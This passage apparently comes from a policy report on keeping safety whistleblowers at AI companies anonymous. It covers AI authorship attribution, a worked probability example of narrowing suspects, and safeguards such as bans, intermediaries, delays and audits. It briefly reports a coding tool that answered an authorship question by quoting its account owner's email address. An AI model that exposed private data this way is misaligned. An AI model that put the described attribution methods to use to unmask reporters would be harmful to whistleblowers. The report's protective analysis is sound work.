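Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, found much weaker results with small open models. The best model identified the author of a blog post 43% of the time from three candidates and 8% from 15, barely better than guessing. But these models received only a label for each candidate and no writing samples, so they had almost nothing to compare. Habib and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4 received a sample from each candidate and achieved an F1 score of 0.84.

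An AI developer could give a leading 2026 model a short list of suspects and years of their chat messages, but none of these studies tested exactly that. The developer could also use an internal model stronger than any it has released. But people write differently in a chat than in a formal report, and someone who fears dismissal may try to disguise their style. The model could therefore be more or less accurate at identifying the writer than in any of the published tests.

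Rewriting the report with AI only partly protects the author's anonymity. Zhang and Zhang found that a simple paraphrase reduced their agent's score for one suspect from 0.83 to 0.76. Rewriting aimed at the features that had identified the author reduced it to 0.56, which was close to random. A paraphrase keeps the facts and the argument, and Desai and colleagues found that these can still identify the author.

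### A worked example

Suppose a company has 4,000 staff and receives an anonymous report that a safety test was badly designed. Only 25 people knew about the test, and only six of them opened its results in the week before the report. The report quotes those results, so an investigator assumes that one of the six wrote it. If the investigator has no other reason to suspect anyone, each of the six has a 1/6 probability, or about 17%, of being the author.

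The investigator then compares the report with samples of each person's writing and finds that its style is eight times as likely if Ana wrote it as if any one of the other five did. All six were equally likely before the comparison, so Ana gets a weight of 8 and the others get a weight of 1 each, for a total of 13. The probability that Ana wrote the report is therefore 8/13, or about 62%, and the probability for each of the others is 1/13, or about 8%.

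The table applies the same style comparison to different groups of suspects.

| Who could have written the report | People | Ana's probability before the style comparison | Ana's probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone at the company | 4,000 | 0.025% | 0.2% |
| Those who knew about the test | 25 | 4% | 25% |
| Those who opened the results that week | 6 | 17% | 62% |

An 8-to-1 style match would be almost useless on its own in a company of 4,000 people, but it becomes dangerous to the reporter once knowledge of the test and the access records have narrowed the candidates to six.

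The calculation depends on several assumptions, including that the author is one of the six. If the investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that one of the other 19 people who knew about the test wrote the report, perhaps after hearing the results from a colleague, the probability that Ana wrote it falls to 55%.

Another assumption is that all six were equally likely at first. Suppose Ana has often criticised the company's tests in meetings, and the investigator initially considers her three times as likely as each colleague to have written the report. The probability that she wrote it then rises to 24/29, or 83%. Someone who has already raised concerns openly may therefore get less protection from an anonymous channel, and may also be suspected of writing other people's reports.

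The style comparison must also add evidence the investigator hasn't already used. A language model's output might point to Ana because the report discusses a subject she works on, but the investigator already used that fact to cut the list to six. Counting it twice would make the case against her look stronger than it is.

Finally, the 8-to-1 figure has to be accurate. Zhang and Zhang's best result corresponds to odds of about 5 to 1, assuming their agent missed true matches as often as it made false ones, which would put Ana at 50%. Their result with ten writing samples corresponds to about 2 to 1, which would put her at 29%.

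Even at 62%, there is a 38% chance that Ana had nothing to do with the report. That would be poor evidence for a formal accusation, but a manager could quietly leave her off the next project without having to prove anything.

### Follow-up questions

Investigators often need to ask follow-up questions, and the answers can reduce the anonymity set further. Suppose the investigator in the example asks whether the reporter attended the meeting where the test was approved, and the reporter says yes. If Ana and two of the other five were there, the probability that she is the reporter rises from 62% to 8/10, or 80%. If she was not there and the answer is true, she can't be the reporter.

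The investigator may have a good reason for asking whether the reporter attended the meeting, because someone who was there is a better witness than someone who heard about it. Each reply also adds text for a style comparison, and its timing could reveal when the reporter was free to write.

Anonymous reporters at OpenAI can decline to answer an investigator's questions, but the investigator may then lack enough evidence to continue. Investigators could reduce this problem by asking about the evidence instead of the reporter. For example, "Which records would show this?" may be as useful as "How do you know?" and reveals less about the reporter. The hotline's vendor could also review each question before sending it and warn the reporter if the answer might identify them.

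### Rules on identifying reporters

The simplest safeguard is a rule against trying to identify an anonymous reporter. OpenAI explicitly banned this in 2024 but left the ban out of its 2026 policy. To be effective today, a ban should name the methods it covers, including searches of access logs, AI searches of company messages and comparisons of writing style. It should apply to security staff and executives as well as the reporter's manager.

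A manager may still recognise a familiar phrase in an anonymous report, but a ban on trying to identify reporters can forbid the manager from checking the suspicion, sharing it or acting on it. The ban also makes deliberate searches riskier for the person running them, especially if the company automatically records every search of its logs and someone outside the security team reviews those records.

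Anonymity is harder to protect during a leak investigation. If a newspaper publishes information that an employee also sent to the hotline, the security team has a legitimate reason to look for the source and may find the person who made the internal report. The company could require the team to keep that person's name from managers unless there is separate evidence of a leak. It would also need exceptions for court orders and threats of violence, approved by someone the report does not accuse. The main drawback of a strict ban on identifying whoever made a report is that the company would find it harder to discipline someone who knowingly makes a false one.

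OpenAI's terms for the European Union offer part of this protection. Their consent rule covers a reporter's name and any other information from which the reporter's identity "may be directly or indirectly deduced". This should include a list of people who opened a document, or a distinctive sentence from the report. The rule limits what authorised staff may pass on, but it does not expressly forbid them from working out the name themselves. AIWI found no detailed framework for confidentiality in the rest of the policy.

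### Separating investigators from security staff

At OpenAI, Security is one of the teams that may lead a misconduct inquiry. The people who investigate a concern could therefore be the same people who search for leakers, or their close colleagues. Even if they behave properly, the person who raised the concern has no way to confirm it.

A company could instead give anonymous reports to a small compliance team with no direct access to security logs. When that team needs records, it could ask for a broad set, such as the logs for every safety test that quarter, so that the request does not reveal which test the report concerns. Whoever supplies the logs could first remove the names of people who only read the files.

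This slows investigations, and the compliance team would need enough technical knowledge to understand what it receives. Some reports have to reach security staff immediately. If an engineer reports that someone is copying model weights, waiting for a broader set of logs could allow the theft to succeed. The company could let compliance pass on the urgent facts without the report's full text.

### Personal devices and outside intermediaries

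Companies can prevent many device and network traces by letting staff reach the hotline from a personal device without a company login. Anthropic's and OpenAI's hotlines both have public web addresses. Publishing the policy also helps, because staff can then read it without using a company device or login.

Anyone on the internet can open a public hotline's form, so competitors or pranksters could send false reports. The evidence can also be weaker. OpenAI generally treats taking documents outside its IT system as misconduct unless the law protects it, so a person using their own device may have to describe a document from memory. It would be better for the reporter to name the record and for the investigator to retrieve it, again as part of a larger batch.

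An outside intermediary can protect against more of the ways a report can reveal its author. It could confirm that the reporter works at the company, remove details the investigator doesn't need, and rewrite the report in its own words so that the company never sees the original text. The reporter would have to trust the intermediary with their name and perhaps confidential information.

The intermediary would also need technical expertise. If it rewrote "the model received only one attempt at each question" as "the test was inadequate", it would protect the reporter but remove the fact that made the report useful. Using an AI tool for the rewriting is also risky. In an early run of Desai and colleagues' experiments, a coding tool was asked who wrote a text by the owner of the account it was running under, and it quoted that account's email address. A vendor that offers AI rewriting should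 keep the tool separate from the employer's systems and accounts.

For serious concerns, AIWI recommends consulting an independent lawyer first. A lawyer can help an employee decide what to report and where, and normally owes them a duty of confidentiality. Good advice may be expensive or hard to find quickly, though AIWI helps insiders find lawyers who work for free.

### Delayed and pooled reports

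An intermediary could wait before passing a report on. In the worked example, six people had opened the results within a week. If 40 had opened them after a month, and nothing in the report revealed when its author had read them, the same style comparison would put the probability that Ana wrote it at 8/47, or 17%.

Delaying a report is a poor choice for a concern about next week's release, but it works better for past conduct, such as a misleading statement in a document the company published months ago. The reporter should choose whether to delay, because they know how urgent the problem is.

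Pooling means holding a report until other people raise the same concern, then sending the company a single combined account. Managers would find it harder to dismiss a problem that several people noticed independently, and the combined text would be harder to match to any one person's writing style. But pooling doesn't necessarily make each person safer. If the company knows that two of the six people wrote the combined report, each has a 1/3 probability of being an author before any other evidence is considered, compared with 1/6 for a report by one person. The intermediary would therefore have to hide the number of contributors, even though that number helps make the report persuasive.

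Safety reports are also likely to be rare, so a second person may never come forward. The intermediary would need to agree a deadline with the first reporter, after which it would send the report alone or withdraw it.

### Independent audits of the hotline

An independent auditor could check the promises about metadata by reading the vendor's contract and inspecting the platform. The auditor could also review the company's search records for signs that someone had tried to identify a reporter. An audit would cost money and give another outside party access to sensitive systems, and the company would have to repeat it because software and contracts change.

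An audit of the platform would not show how much the reports reveal about who wrote them. To test this, an auditor could ask staff volunteers to write realistic reports about old safety tests, then use the company's logs, message archive and AI models to try to identify who wrote each one. The auditor would have to keep the volunteers' names and the methods secret, because the company would otherwise learn how to identify real reporters. The company could publish the success rate so that staff could judge how much protection the hotline offers before they use it.
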